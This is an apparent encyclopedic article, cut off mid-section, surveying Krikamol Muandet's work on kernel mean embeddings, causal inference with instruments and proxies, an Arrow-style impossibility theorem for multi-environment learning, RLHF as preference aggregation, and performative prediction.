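# Krikamol Muandet on causality, performativity and social choice in trustworthy machine learning

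## Muandet's career and his kernel methods for causal inference

Krikamol Muandet is a machine-learning researcher from Thailand who leads the Rational Intelligence Lab at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarland, Germany. He works on learning from data that come from several different sources, estimating cause and effect without experiments, and predictions that people react to. He became known for his work on kernel methods, a family of algorithms that use a function to measure how similar two data points are. Most of his early papers extend these methods from single data points to whole probability distributions, and much of his later work on causality depends on this extension.

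Muandet took a master's degree in machine learning at University College London, where he worked mainly with Yee Whye Teh, then did his doctorate in Tübingen under Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Silbersalz Festival's short biography, *Krikamol Muandet*, gives 2015 as the year of the doctorate. He lectured in mathematics at Mahidol University in Thailand for two years and returned to the Max Planck Institute in 2018 as a research group leader. He moved to CISPA in September 2022; Theobald (2022) had announced the appointment that May in *Dr. Krikamol Muandet to become new CISPA faculty member*. He has held tenure at CISPA since 2026.

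The group's page on CISPA's website divides its research into prediction, causation and regulation. Its work on prediction concerns algorithms that keep working when the data change. Its work on causation covers hidden common causes, the effects of treatments on whole distributions of outcomes, and decisions made by algorithms. Its work on regulation concerns deploying models among people who differ and may try to manipulate the system. This work draws on game theory, mechanism design (the design of rules for self-interested participants) and social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

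### Environments, risk and uncertainty

In an interview with Theobald (2026), in *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review*, Muandet described a system that learns to detect skin cancer from one hospital's images. It may become overconfident when it is used on patients with other skin tones or photographs from other cameras. His papers call each such source of data an environment. An environment can be a hospital, a demographic group or a single person, and each has its own probability distribution.

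The risk of a model in an environment is its average loss there, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Since nobody knows the true distribution, the standard method is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images come from hospital A and 100 from hospital B. A model that errs on 5 per cent of A's images and 40 per cent of B's has an empirical risk of 8.5 per cent. That figure looks respectable but is of almost no use to a patient at B. If the model is then used in a clinic that resembles B, its error rate jumps. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a model is used on follow a different distribution from the data it was trained on.

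Some uncertainty is due to chance and remains however much one knows, as with the next toss of a coin known to be fair. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, as with a bent coin that nobody has tossed yet, and more data can reduce it. A single probability of 50 per cent could describe either coin, but a credal set distinguishes them. It is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, used when nothing justifies picking one of them. If hospital A finds cancer in 10 per cent of its images and hospital B in 30 per cent, and nobody knows what mixture of the two a new clinic will resemble, the clinic's credal set contains every rate from 10 to 30 per cent. Muandet's later papers on imprecise learning and credal two-sample tests start from this kind of ignorance.

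### A distribution as a single point

Take the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), known as a Gaussian kernel. It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Fix x, and k(x, ·) is a function in its own right, a bump centred on x. Such bumps belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions in which distances and angles work as they do in ordinary geometry, although the number of dimensions may be infinite. The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P is the average bump:

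μ(P) = E[k(X, ·)], with X drawn from P.

To estimate it from a sample, one averages the bumps centred on the data points.

Berlinet and Thomas-Agnan, and later Smola and colleagues, formulated the idea in the 2000s, before Muandet's work on it. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016) brought the theory and its applications together in their survey, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*. One advantage they point to is that the embedding avoids estimating a probability density, which is hard in high dimensions. Another is that the same formulas apply to graphs and text as well as numbers, because kernels exist for all three.

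How much of a distribution survives the averaging depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = xy only the mean survives, and a polynomial kernel of degree m, with a positive constant added to the product, preserves the first m moments. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings, and the Gaussian kernel has this property. The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square needs nothing beyond averages of the kernel over pairs of points:

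MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q.

A small example shows why the choice of kernel matters. Suppose a treatment leaves each patient at −1 or +1 with equal chance, while every untreated patient ends at 0. Both means are 0, so the average effect is 0, and with the linear kernel all three terms of the formula are also 0. With the Gaussian kernel, the first term is ½(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.568, because two independent treated outcomes are equal half the time and 2 apart otherwise. The middle term is twice exp(−½), or about 1.213, because a treated and an untreated outcome are always 1 apart. The last term is 1 because all untreated outcomes are equal. The squared MMD is therefore 0.568 − 1.213 + 1, or about 0.355.

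That number has no natural unit and depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel ten times as wide, exp(−(x − y)²/200), the squared distance between the same two distributions is about 0.00007. A characteristic kernel guarantees that the distance is above zero, but a badly chosen width can make the sample needed to tell it from noise far larger.

### Counterfactual mean embeddings

Muandet, Kanagawa and colleagues (2018) argue in *Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* for estimating a treatment's effect on the whole distribution of outcomes. They give the example of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients whose pressure was already high and lowers it in patients whose pressure was already low. An analyst who compared only the averages could conclude that the drug does nothing.

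They use the standard potential outcomes framework. Each patient has covariates X (age, weight, medical record), receives the treatment (T = 1) or does not (T = 0), and has two potential outcomes, Y₁ with the treatment and Y₀ without it. Only one of the two is ever observed. They want to estimate the distribution of Y₀ among the treated patients, which describes how those patients would have fared without the treatment. They cannot simply use the outcomes of untreated patients, because the two groups differ. Doctors tend to prescribe blood pressure drugs to people with high blood pressure, for example. The estimator accounts for this difference in steps.

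1. From the untreated patients alone, learn how the distribution of outcomes depends on the covariates. The method is kernel ridge regression, an ordinary smoothed regression except that the predicted quantity is an embedding.
2. Evaluate that regression at the covariates of every treated patient and average the results. This yields the counterfactual mean embedding.
3. Measure the distance between this embedding and the embedding of the outcomes that the treated patients actually had. The authors call the distance a kernel treatment effect.

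The second step amounts to reweighting. The counterfactual embedding is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the outcomes of the untreated patients, with weights β = (K + nεI)⁻¹K̃1. K holds the similarities among the n untreated patients, K̃ the similarities between untreated and treated patients, ε is a smoothing constant, I is the identity matrix, and 1 is a vector that averages over the treated group. The estimator for the effect on the whole population weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. In a randomised trial where each patient has an even chance of treatment, this reduces to plain averages.

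The result has a causal meaning under two assumptions. The first is that there is no hidden confounder, meaning an unmeasured factor that influences both the choice of treatment and the potential outcomes once the covariates are taken into account. The second is overlap, which means that the same kinds of patient must occur in both groups, since otherwise the regression lacks the data it needs. Muandet and his co-authors proved that under mild technical conditions the estimator converges to its target without any assumption about the shape of the distributions. If there is a hidden confounder, the estimator still converges, but to something other than the causal effect, and collecting more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

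With a linear kernel, the kernel treatment effect compares only means, so the usual comparison of averages is a special case. With a characteristic kernel, the population effect is zero only if the two outcome distributions are identical. The outcomes may also be images, sequences or graphs, for which a difference of averages may make little sense. However, the method still compares populations, not individual patients. If half the patients would end at −1 without the drug and half at +1, and the drug swaps the two, every patient's outcome changes by 2 but the distribution stays the same, so the kernel treatment effect is zero. No comparison of the two distributions can detect these changes, and nobody observes both outcomes for one patient.

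The 2018 estimator also produces a best estimate without measuring its uncertainty. *Bayesian Counterfactual Mean Embeddings and Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) builds on it with a Bayesian model that measures this uncertainty through the covariance of the estimated embedding.

### When a common cause goes unmeasured

In *Krikamol Muandet*, an ELLIS Institute Tübingen profile from his years as a Max Planck group leader, Muandet said he aimed to bridge the gap between randomised experiments and inference from observed data. Hidden confounders are the main obstacle. For example, people with more schooling earn more, but family background affects both schooling and earnings, and no list of covariates captures all of it. In symbols, Y = f(X) + ε, where X is schooling, Y is earnings and f is the causal relationship. The error ε is correlated with X, so an ordinary regression of Y on X does not recover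 f.

Economists get around this with an instrumental variable Z, a source of variation that resembles an experiment. It must influence X, it must affect Y only through X, and it must be independent of the hidden causes. A well-known instrument for schooling is season of birth. Under compulsory attendance laws it shifts how long a pupil stays in school, and presumably it has no other bearing on earnings. The three conditions imply an equation that no longer contains the confounder:

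E[Y | Z] = E[f(X) | Z].

The classical procedure solves it in two stages, first predicting X from Z and then regressing Y on the prediction. When f is non-linear, the first stage is hard because it has to estimate the whole distribution of X given Z, and its errors carry over into the second stage.

Muandet, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Dual Instrumental Variable Regression*, removed the first stage. They rewrote the problem as a contest between the candidate f and an auxiliary function u of outcome and instrument:

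minimise over f, maximise over u: E[(f(X) − Y)u(Y, Z)] − ½E[u(Y, Z)²].

For a given f, the maximisation finds the u that lines up best with the remaining errors. The minimisation then adjusts f until no such pattern is left. With kernels, this minimax problem has a closed-form solution, which was competitive with more complicated algorithms in experiments. Muandet and his co-authors noted that u plays a role similar to an instrument's but cannot be one, because it depends on the outcome. In an alternative formulation by Liao and colleagues, u depends on Z alone.

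The maximum moment restriction, which Muandet and co-authors introduced in *Kernel Conditional Moment Test via Maximum Moment Restriction* (2020), goes further and does away with the contest. If f is right, its errors average to zero at every value of the instrument, and so they are uncorrelated with every function h of Z. Checking every h is impossible. If one admits only functions of length at most 1 in the kernel's space, the worst violation has an exact formula, for the same geometric reason that the MMD has one:

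R(f) = E[(Y − f(X))(Y′ − f(X′))k(Z, Z′)],

where the primes mark a second, independent observation. Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Moment Restriction for Instrumental Variable Regression*, turned this into an estimator and illustrated the problem with airline tickets. The aim is to learn how price affects sales, conferences and pandemics move both, and the cost of fuel can serve as the instrument because it reaches sales only through the price. Take two days with similar fuel costs on which f underestimates sales. Both errors are positive and the kernel value is high, so the pair adds to R(f). If the errors have nothing to do with fuel costs, such contributions cancel on average. For a suitable kernel R(f) is zero exactly when the errors average to zero at every value of Z. Instrumental-variable regression thereby becomes a single round of empirical risk minimisation,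 with an unusual risk, and the ordinary training algorithms for neural networks apply to it.

These methods don't help if the instrument is bad. When Z has little effect on X, the data contain little information about f, and a researcher has to argue that Z is independent of the hidden causes. *Proximal Causal Learning with Kernels* (Mastouri, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medicine that patients must pay for. Education might look like an instrument for who takes it, but education is linked to income and neighbourhood, which affect health in other ways.

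Their alternative starts from the opposite kind of variable. Where an instrument must be independent of the confounder, a proxy is useful because it depends on it. In an example they take from Deaner, the question is how repeating a school year (A) affects a child's maths score (Y). The hidden confounder U is the child's willingness to learn. A cognitive and behavioural test (W) reflects U imperfectly, so adjusting for W as if it were U would leave some bias. A second test result after the repeated year (Z) makes it possible to correct for the imperfection. One looks for a bridge function h that satisfies

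E[Y | A = a, Z = z] = E[h(a, W) | A = a, Z = z]

for all a and z, and then averages h(a, W) over the distribution of W in the whole population. The result is the expected score if every child had A = a. If W happened to equal U, the procedure would collapse into ordinary adjustment for a measured confounder.

Mastouri and her co-authors estimated h in two ways, once with two successive ridge regressions and once in a single step with the maximum moment restriction. They proved that both converge, and both did well on synthetic data and on data simulating a real task. They used simulations because the experimenter knows the true effect only in simulated data. The method assumes that, given the confounder, the first test is unrelated to the repeated year and to the second test, and that the second test has no link of its own to the maths score. The two proxies must also be rich enough to capture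 the confounder. If willingness to learn came in five grades, each test would need at least five distinct results. Nobody can verify this from the data, since U is by definition missing from them.

Most recently, in *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Zhang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) modelled the unknown function f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that data narrow down. They did this for both instruments and proxies. In the instrumental case, they proved that the centre of the resulting distribution coincides with an existing kernel estimator, so the best estimate is unchanged. The method adds a spread around that estimate, which measures epistemic uncertainty, and a systematic way to choose the kernel's settings. They checked how often the stated ranges contained the truth, and whether accuracy improved when the method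 withheld its least certain answers. The spread is valid only under the usual identification assumptions. It measures uncertainty about f given a valid instrument or adequate proxies, so it does not include doubt about whether the instrument itself is valid.

### Other work with embeddings

Two early results concern estimating the embedding itself. *Kernel Mean Shrinkage Estimators* (2014) builds on James and Stein's discovery that, in several dimensions, pulling the sample mean towards a fixed point can make it more accurate. Applying this idea to the embedding gives a lower mean squared error than the plain average of kernel functions. In *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2016), Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet then showed that, for a broad class of kernels, the worst-case error cannot fall faster than 1/√n, however smooth the kernel or the density. The plain average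 already attains that rate, so other estimators can reduce the error but cannot improve the worst-case rate.

In *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics*, the group (Naslidnyk, Chau and colleagues, 2025) replaced the mean with quantiles, the cut-off points below which a given share of the data falls, taken along every direction of the kernel's space. In the worked example above, even the linear kernel then distinguishes the treated from the untreated, because the lower half of the treated quantiles sits at −1 and the upper half at +1, while all the untreated quantiles are 0. The group proved that quantiles separate every pair of distributions that means separate, and with some kernels more. Their estimator runs in near-linear time, while the usual estimate of the MMD takes time proportional to n². In tests of whether two samples share a distribution, it often beat MMD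 estimates with similar running time.

Muandet also worked with Junhyung Park on foundations. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Park and Muandet, 2020) defined the conditional embedding, the quantity predicted in the regression step described earlier, without the stringent assumptions that had hindered its analysis. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) proposed causal spaces, which extend an ordinary probability space with rules for what happens under intervention. Causal spaces can accommodate cycles and processes in continuous time. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) continues this work.

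Other papers treat a whole sample as one training example. *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines* (Muandet, Dinuzzo and colleagues, 2012) extends the support vector machine, a standard classifier, from points to distributions. Muandet (2013) used the same idea in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection* to find groups whose members are unusual in aggregate, and tested it on sky survey and particle physics data. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier on embedded samples of two variables to tell which one causes the other.

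Also in 2013, Muandet published his first work on the problem of several environments, with David Balduzzi and Schölkopf. Their method transforms the data to make the environments as alike as possible while preserving the relationship between features and target. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) counts it among the earliest attempts to learn such invariant features, which others later pursued with neural networks. By 2020, when *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reviewed a decade of this research, the approach was popular and had drawn criticism. The two hospitals above illustrate one difficulty. If A finds cancer in 10 per cent of its images and B in 30 per cent, a perfect detector must raise the alarm three times as often at B, so a feature with the same distribution at both hospitals cannot detect cancer perfectly at both.

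## The impossibility theorem for learning from many groups, and its ways out

When several hospitals train one diagnostic model together, the model that works best for one may work badly for another, so they need a rule for choosing a single model based on their separate results. In *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (written in 2022 and presented at a workshop in 2023), Muandet proved that no such rule can satisfy four conditions at once, though each seems reasonable on its own.

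Muandet adapted a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any collection of individual rankings into one collective ranking. Unanimous preferences had to prevail, and the collective order of two options could depend only on how people ranked those two. With three or more options, the only rules that qualify are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Muandet replaced the options with models and the voters with environments.

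### A learning algorithm as a rule of choice

Muandet treats an algorithm as a rule of choice that takes a set of candidate models and returns the ones it ranks best. The algorithm ranks them using a risk profile, which lists every model's risk in every environment. This definition leaves out almost everything that usually distinguishes one algorithm from another, such as network architecture and optimisation.

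He requires the choices to be internally consistent. An algorithm that picks h from a set must also pick h from any subset that contains h. If it treats g and h as equally good in one set and picks h from a larger set containing that one, it must pick g there too. An algorithm that prefers f to g but switches to g once h becomes available is therefore inconsistent. Any algorithm that minimises a single number meets the requirement. Muandet showed that the pairwise choices of a consistent algorithm form a complete and transitive ranking, so he only has to consider pairs in the rest of the argument.

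The four conditions are these:

- Pareto optimality: if f has a lower risk than g in every environment, the algorithm picks f over g.
- Independence of irrelevant hypotheses: the choice between f and g depends on those two models and not on any third.
- Invariance restriction: the choice stays the same if someone multiplies an environment's risks by a positive number or adds a constant to them, even with different numbers for different environments.
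- Collective intelligence: there is no single environment whose better model always wins, whatever the risks elsewhere.

Three hospitals and three models show how the conditions collide.

| Risk at | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hospital B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hospital C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Two hospitals out of three do better with f than with g, two do better with g than with h, and two do better with h than with f, so majority comparison produces a cycle. Averaging produces a tie, because every model has an average risk of 0.2. If hospital A records its losses in a unit one tenth the size, its figures become 1, 2 and 3, and the averages for f, g and h become 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. Averaging now picks f, the best model for A, although no hospital's ranking has changed. Minimising the worst risk also picks f after the change, where before there was a three-way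 tie at 0.3, so both rules break the invariance restriction.

Muandet proves that no internally consistent algorithm meets all four conditions for every possible risk profile. The proof uses decisive sets of environments. A set is decisive for model f over model g if the algorithm ranks f above g whenever f has lower risk throughout the set, whatever happens outside it. By Pareto optimality, the set of all environments is decisive. Muandet first shows that a set decisive for one pair of models is decisive for every pair. He then splits a decisive set in two and considers a profile in which f has lower risk than both g and h in the first part, while f and h both have lower risk than g in the second. Since f has lower risk than g throughout the set, the algorithm must rank f above g.

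Suppose it also ranks h at least as high as f. Then it ranks h above g, even though h is guaranteed a lower risk than g only in the second part of the profile, so the second part is decisive by itself. If it instead ranks f above h, the first part is decisive by the same reasoning. Either way, there is a smaller decisive set. Repeated splitting therefore leaves a single decisive environment, which is the dictator that the fourth condition forbids.

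Muandet requires at least three environments and writes that the result does not hold for two. This requirement looks unnecessary, because two environments can be split into one and one, and Arrow's theorem needs three alternatives but only two voters.

As a corollary, an algorithm that satisfies the other three conditions must minimise the risk in one environment and ignore the rest, except that a second environment may break exact ties. Muandet describes this algorithm as standard ERM and sees support in experiments, including those of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, where specialised methods failed to beat ERM. But ERM in those experiments minimised the loss over the pooled data of all training environments. It compares losses across environments just as averaging does, so it violates the invariance restriction and is not the algorithm in the corollary.

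### Are losses in different groups really incomparable?

Much current practice breaks the same condition. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, usually by minimizing a weighted sum of their local losses. Multiplying one hospital's losses by ten then has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten. Whether this use of sums should be a concern depends on whether losses from different participants can be meaningfully added.

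Muandet asks whether a new COVID-19 diagnosis system brings the same improvement over the old one at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore as at Siriraj Hospital in Thailand. If nobody can answer with a clear yes, he argues, the algorithm may use only each hospital's ranking of the models. He calls this informational incomparability. Its causes may be physical (data cannot leave millions of phones), legal (Europe's data protection rules) or cultural (the same system can affect two societies differently). It may also come from the data themselves, because no common scale relates an error in a text to an error in an image. Economists have long had the same dispute about comparing one person's welfare with another's.

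The argument is weak for plain error rates. Misreading 30 per cent of images means the same thing in Baltimore and Bangkok, and multiplying that rate by ten would give an impossible 300 per cent. The argument is stronger for the harm that errors cause, since a missed tumour does more harm where the patient will not see another doctor for years. Even then, a rough comparison is usually possible. Suppose one model has risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.40 at hospitals A, B and C, and another has risks of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10. Rankings alone favour the first model, which does better at two of the three hospitals. But anyone who assumes that a unit of loss at one hospital matters at most four times as much as at another should choose the second. Even if losses at A and B count four times as much as those at C, switching to the second model adds a weighted loss of 0.16 at A and B combined and removes 0.30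 at C.

Muandet's independence condition, as printed, is also stronger than the one his proof uses. The printed version requires the same choice between two models whenever each environment's ranking of them stays the same. This already ignores the size of the differences, so it seems to imply the invariance restriction, and dropping only that restriction would not avoid the impossibility. The proof requires the same choice only when both models' risks stay the same. Averaging satisfies this weaker condition and fails only the invariance restriction, so comparing losses across environments does offer a way out, as Muandet intended.

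### Muandet's account of the ways out

According to Muandet, an algorithm without internal consistency may change its choice whenever someone adds or removes candidates, which would make model selection extremely hard. Giving up Pareto optimality means sometimes rejecting a model that is better everywhere. Dropping the independence condition makes many rules available, but the choice between two models may then depend on a third that nobody intends to use.

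Another possibility is to assume that some risk profiles never occur. Muandet points out that researchers already do this when they assume that the same causal mechanism operates in every environment, and that this assumption is hard to test. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, covers a classic example from voting, single-peaked preferences. If the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majorities cannot cycle. Suppose f, g and h are the same detector with a low, medium and high threshold for raising the alarm. Hospital C violates the condition because it does best with h and worst with g. If its ranking were h, g, f, then g would beat both f and h by two to one.

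The remaining option is to relax the invariance restriction, which Muandet argues requires first knowing enough about the environments to compare them. More data or larger models are not enough by themselves, because the theorem holds for infinitely many candidate models and takes each environment's risks as given. In his later papers, he mostly accepts that somebody has to make the comparison, and asks who should make it and with what information.

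### Leaving the rule to the user

In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024), Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau, Shahine Bouabid and Muandet let the person who uses the model decide how to weigh average against worst-case risk. Suppose one model has risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 at three hospitals, and another has a risk of 0.25 at each. A health ministry that cares about the average would take the first (0.2 against 0.25). A doctor who does not know which hospital her patients will resemble may prefer the second, because its worst case is 0.25 instead of 0.4. Developers often have to train a model before they know who will use it, so they make this choice arbitrarily. The 2024 method trains a range of predictors in advance, from average-case to worst-case, and the user selects one at deployment.

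This doesn't escape the theorem, since the average and the worst case both compare losses across hospitals. But it lets someone who knows the setting, and can be held accountable for the choice, decide how to compare them.

### Rewarding an honest range

The user's choice also matters when a forecaster is unsure of the odds. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) asked how to pay such a forecaster so that honest reporting earns the most. For a single probability, a long-known answer is to pay 1 − (q − o)², where q is the reported chance of rain and o is 1 if it rains and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 60 per cent earns most, on average, by reporting 60 per cent. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when the honest report is the unique best one.

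A forecaster may be able to say only that the chance lies between 50 and 70 per cent, a range known as a credal set. Singh and colleagues proved that no fixed score is strictly proper for such reports, in line with earlier results by others. Under a proper score, a forecaster who believes the chance is exactly 60 per cent must do at least as well on average by reporting 60 as by reporting the range, and one who believes the range must do at least as well by reporting the range, even if the true chance is 60. Both conditions hold only if the two reports have the same average score when the chance is 60. The same argument applies to every probability in every range, so the score cannot depend on the report at all.

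They get around it by involving the decision-maker who will act on the forecast. The decision-maker announces a rule for aggregating the range, acts on the result, and pays the forecaster a share of the proceeds. The forecaster then gains nothing by lying, but also gains nothing by reporting the full range. If the decision-maker always takes the midpoint, "60 per cent" leads to the same action and the same pay as "50 to 70 per cent". In Arrow's terms, the rule makes one distribution in the credal set a dictator, so the forecaster can report that distribution alone.

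The solution is for the decision-maker to keep the dictator secret, announcing only how the rule will be drawn and drawing it after the forecaster reports. Suppose the draw is uniform over all weightings of the two endpoints and the payoff follows the quadratic formula above. A forecaster who reports only 60 per cent ties the decision-maker to an action suited to 60, even when the drawn weighting gives 52 or 68. The average loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the forecaster does slightly better by reporting honestly.

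The result depends on two assumptions. First, the forecaster must judge their own prospects by the weights that the decision-maker draws, and a forecaster who fears the worst case may refuse to do so. Second, different probabilities must call for different actions, or the actions cannot reveal the range. The paper describes the decision-maker's options as a finite list, but no finite list can distinguish infinitely many ranges. The scheme therefore suits a choice of amount, such as how much electricity to buy, better than a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to carry an umbrella.

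### Votes under social influence

Groups of people add a further problem, because what they say in public may not be what they want. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) models each person's public preferences as a weighted mixture of everyone's private ones. In its example, an influencer gives 0.9 of the weight to their own view and 0.1 to a follower's, while the follower gives 0.6 to the influencer's and 0.4 to their own. Averaging their public positions gives the influencer's view 75 per cent of the weight, and the apparent consensus moves from 0.82 to 0.38 on a scale of options from 0 to 1.

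Adachi and colleagues proved that no aggregation rule applied to public preferences alone finds the true consensus under every pattern of influence, unless everybody has the same favourite. They therefore added private votes, such as one-to-one interviews, which are accurate but more expensive than public ones. Their algorithm puts two options to a public vote in each round and asks for a private vote only while its estimate of the difference between them is too uncertain. It learns from the pairs of votes who influences whom, and uses this to correct the public votes. If the votes contain enough information to identify the influences, the average error and the share of rounds that need a private vote both shrink to zero.

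They tested the method on ten synthetic and "real-world" tasks, running each ten times. The "real-world" tasks included choosing an office temperature for three workers, a project team, a hotel in New Zealand and a site for collecting energy data. The method beat versions that left out the differences between voters or the link between public and private votes. Only a version given the influences in advance needed fewer private votes. No actual group took part, and the preferences came from simulators, formulas and existing datasets. The researchers set the influence weights by hand and used the same mixture model that the algorithm assumes, so the experiments show that the algorithm works when that model is right.

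The comparison problem also remains. The organiser picks a point between maximising the average and protecting the worst-off, and both aims require a common unit of preference. Here the unit comes from voting noise. A person with utility function u votes for x over y with probability σ(u(x) − u(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a utility difference of 1 means they choose the option they prefer 73 per cent of the time. Adding up these utilities assumes that people who vote equally consistently have the same amount at stake, which is doubtful.

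### AI alignment as preference aggregation

A similar formula underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for making language models helpful and safe. People compare pairs of answers to a prompt. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer, and train the language model to produce answers with a high reward. The standard approach treats disagreement as noise around one true reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that if people disagree because they want different things, fitting one reward amounts to an opaque or flawed vote.

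They show that the choice of voting rule can change the winner. In one example, 23 people rank three answers, X, Y and Z. Four rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest of these majorities, X over Y, and elects Y.

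*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), likens RLHF to Borda. With unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the learned reward ranks answers by their chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative, so Z would come first. If developers first replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's verdict, as many do, the reward ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and the three answers tie.

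Halpern and colleagues warn that the Borda rule is sensitive to near-copies, which language models produce in large numbers. Suppose the 23 voters are also offered a paraphrase of Z that fares exactly like Z against X and Y, and they split evenly between the two versions. Y's average share of the vote against the other answers is then 53.6 per cent and Z's is 52.9, so Y overtakes Z although nobody has changed their mind about either. In the terms of Muandet's theorem, RLHF gives up the independence of irrelevant hypotheses. Conitzer and colleagues think that rules based on rankings generally have to weaken this condition to avoid a dictator. Weakening it does more harm when a model generates the irrelevant options itself.

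*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the premise that preferences are the right target for alignment. It argues that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. People would then have to agree on norms instead of preferences, but they would still need a procedure for cases where negotiation fails.

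Muandet appears to have made no direct statement on RLHF or on how to align AI systems with people whose preferences diverge. He comes close to the subject in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*, where he writes that machine learning becomes a social choice problem once models affect society. He also quotes Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, which likens every machine-learning system to "a kind of parliament". Conitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 application of Arrow's theorem to RLHF by another researcher, Mishra.

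## Predictions that change outcomes, and fair decisions about people who respond

The impossibility theorem takes each model's risk in each environment as given. Once an institution starts to use a model, people may react to its predictions, which changes the risks. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) called such predictions performative and gave them a mathematical framework that Muandet's group has since built on.

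### When the data depend on the model

In ordinary supervised learning the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replaced it with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution that results when an institution uses the model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

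The institution rarely knows this map. In practice it retrains, fitting a new model to the data that arose under the last one. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that arises under it returns the same model, but a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk.

An example adapted from their paper shows the difference. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers, and if it forecast a 50 per cent repayment rate for everyone, one group would repay 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. Each percentage point that a forecast moves above or below 50 changes the interest rate enough to move actual repayment by 0.2 points in the same direction. Forecasts of 70 and 30 then produce actual rates of 74 and 26. Retraining repeatedly leads to forecasts of 75 and 25, which match the actual rates. Yet forecasts of about 83 and 17 have a lower average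 squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the actual rates are then about 77 and 23. More extreme forecasts push repayment rates closer to 0 or 100 per cent, where outcomes are easier to predict, so the bank reduces its error partly by making the second group default more often.

They proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped in the model's parameters) and small changes in the model change the data only slightly. If one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on how much the model affects the data. It proves that any online algorithm converges to stability if it has sublinear regret, meaning that its average excess loss over the best fixed model shrinks to zero.

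In this framework the same model always produces the same data. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj relaxed that in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), where tomorrow's distribution also depends on today's. They write d for the distribution and Tr for the transition map:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁, θₜ).

### From a test group to everyone else

A route-planning app predicts a traffic jam on a bridge, drivers avoid the bridge, and the jam never forms. This prediction is self-negating, unlike the bank's self-fulfilling one. Suppose the app's developer tests a new model on users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, including Muandet, studied what can be learned from such a test about the model's later errors. Earlier work had mostly studied whole populations and whether retraining stabilizes.

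The answer depends on who reacts to the forecasts. If only the testers see them, the company retrains on data distorted by the testers' reactions, while other drivers in the Bay Area behave as before. If the company trains on old trips and then releases the model, only the population reacts. Often both groups react, and in the worst case they react in opposite ways. Suppose the app predicts a 20-minute delay. The testers trust it and drive in a way that causes the delay, so the measured error is zero. After the release, other drivers avoid the road, the delay vanishes and the forecast is wrong by 20 minutes.

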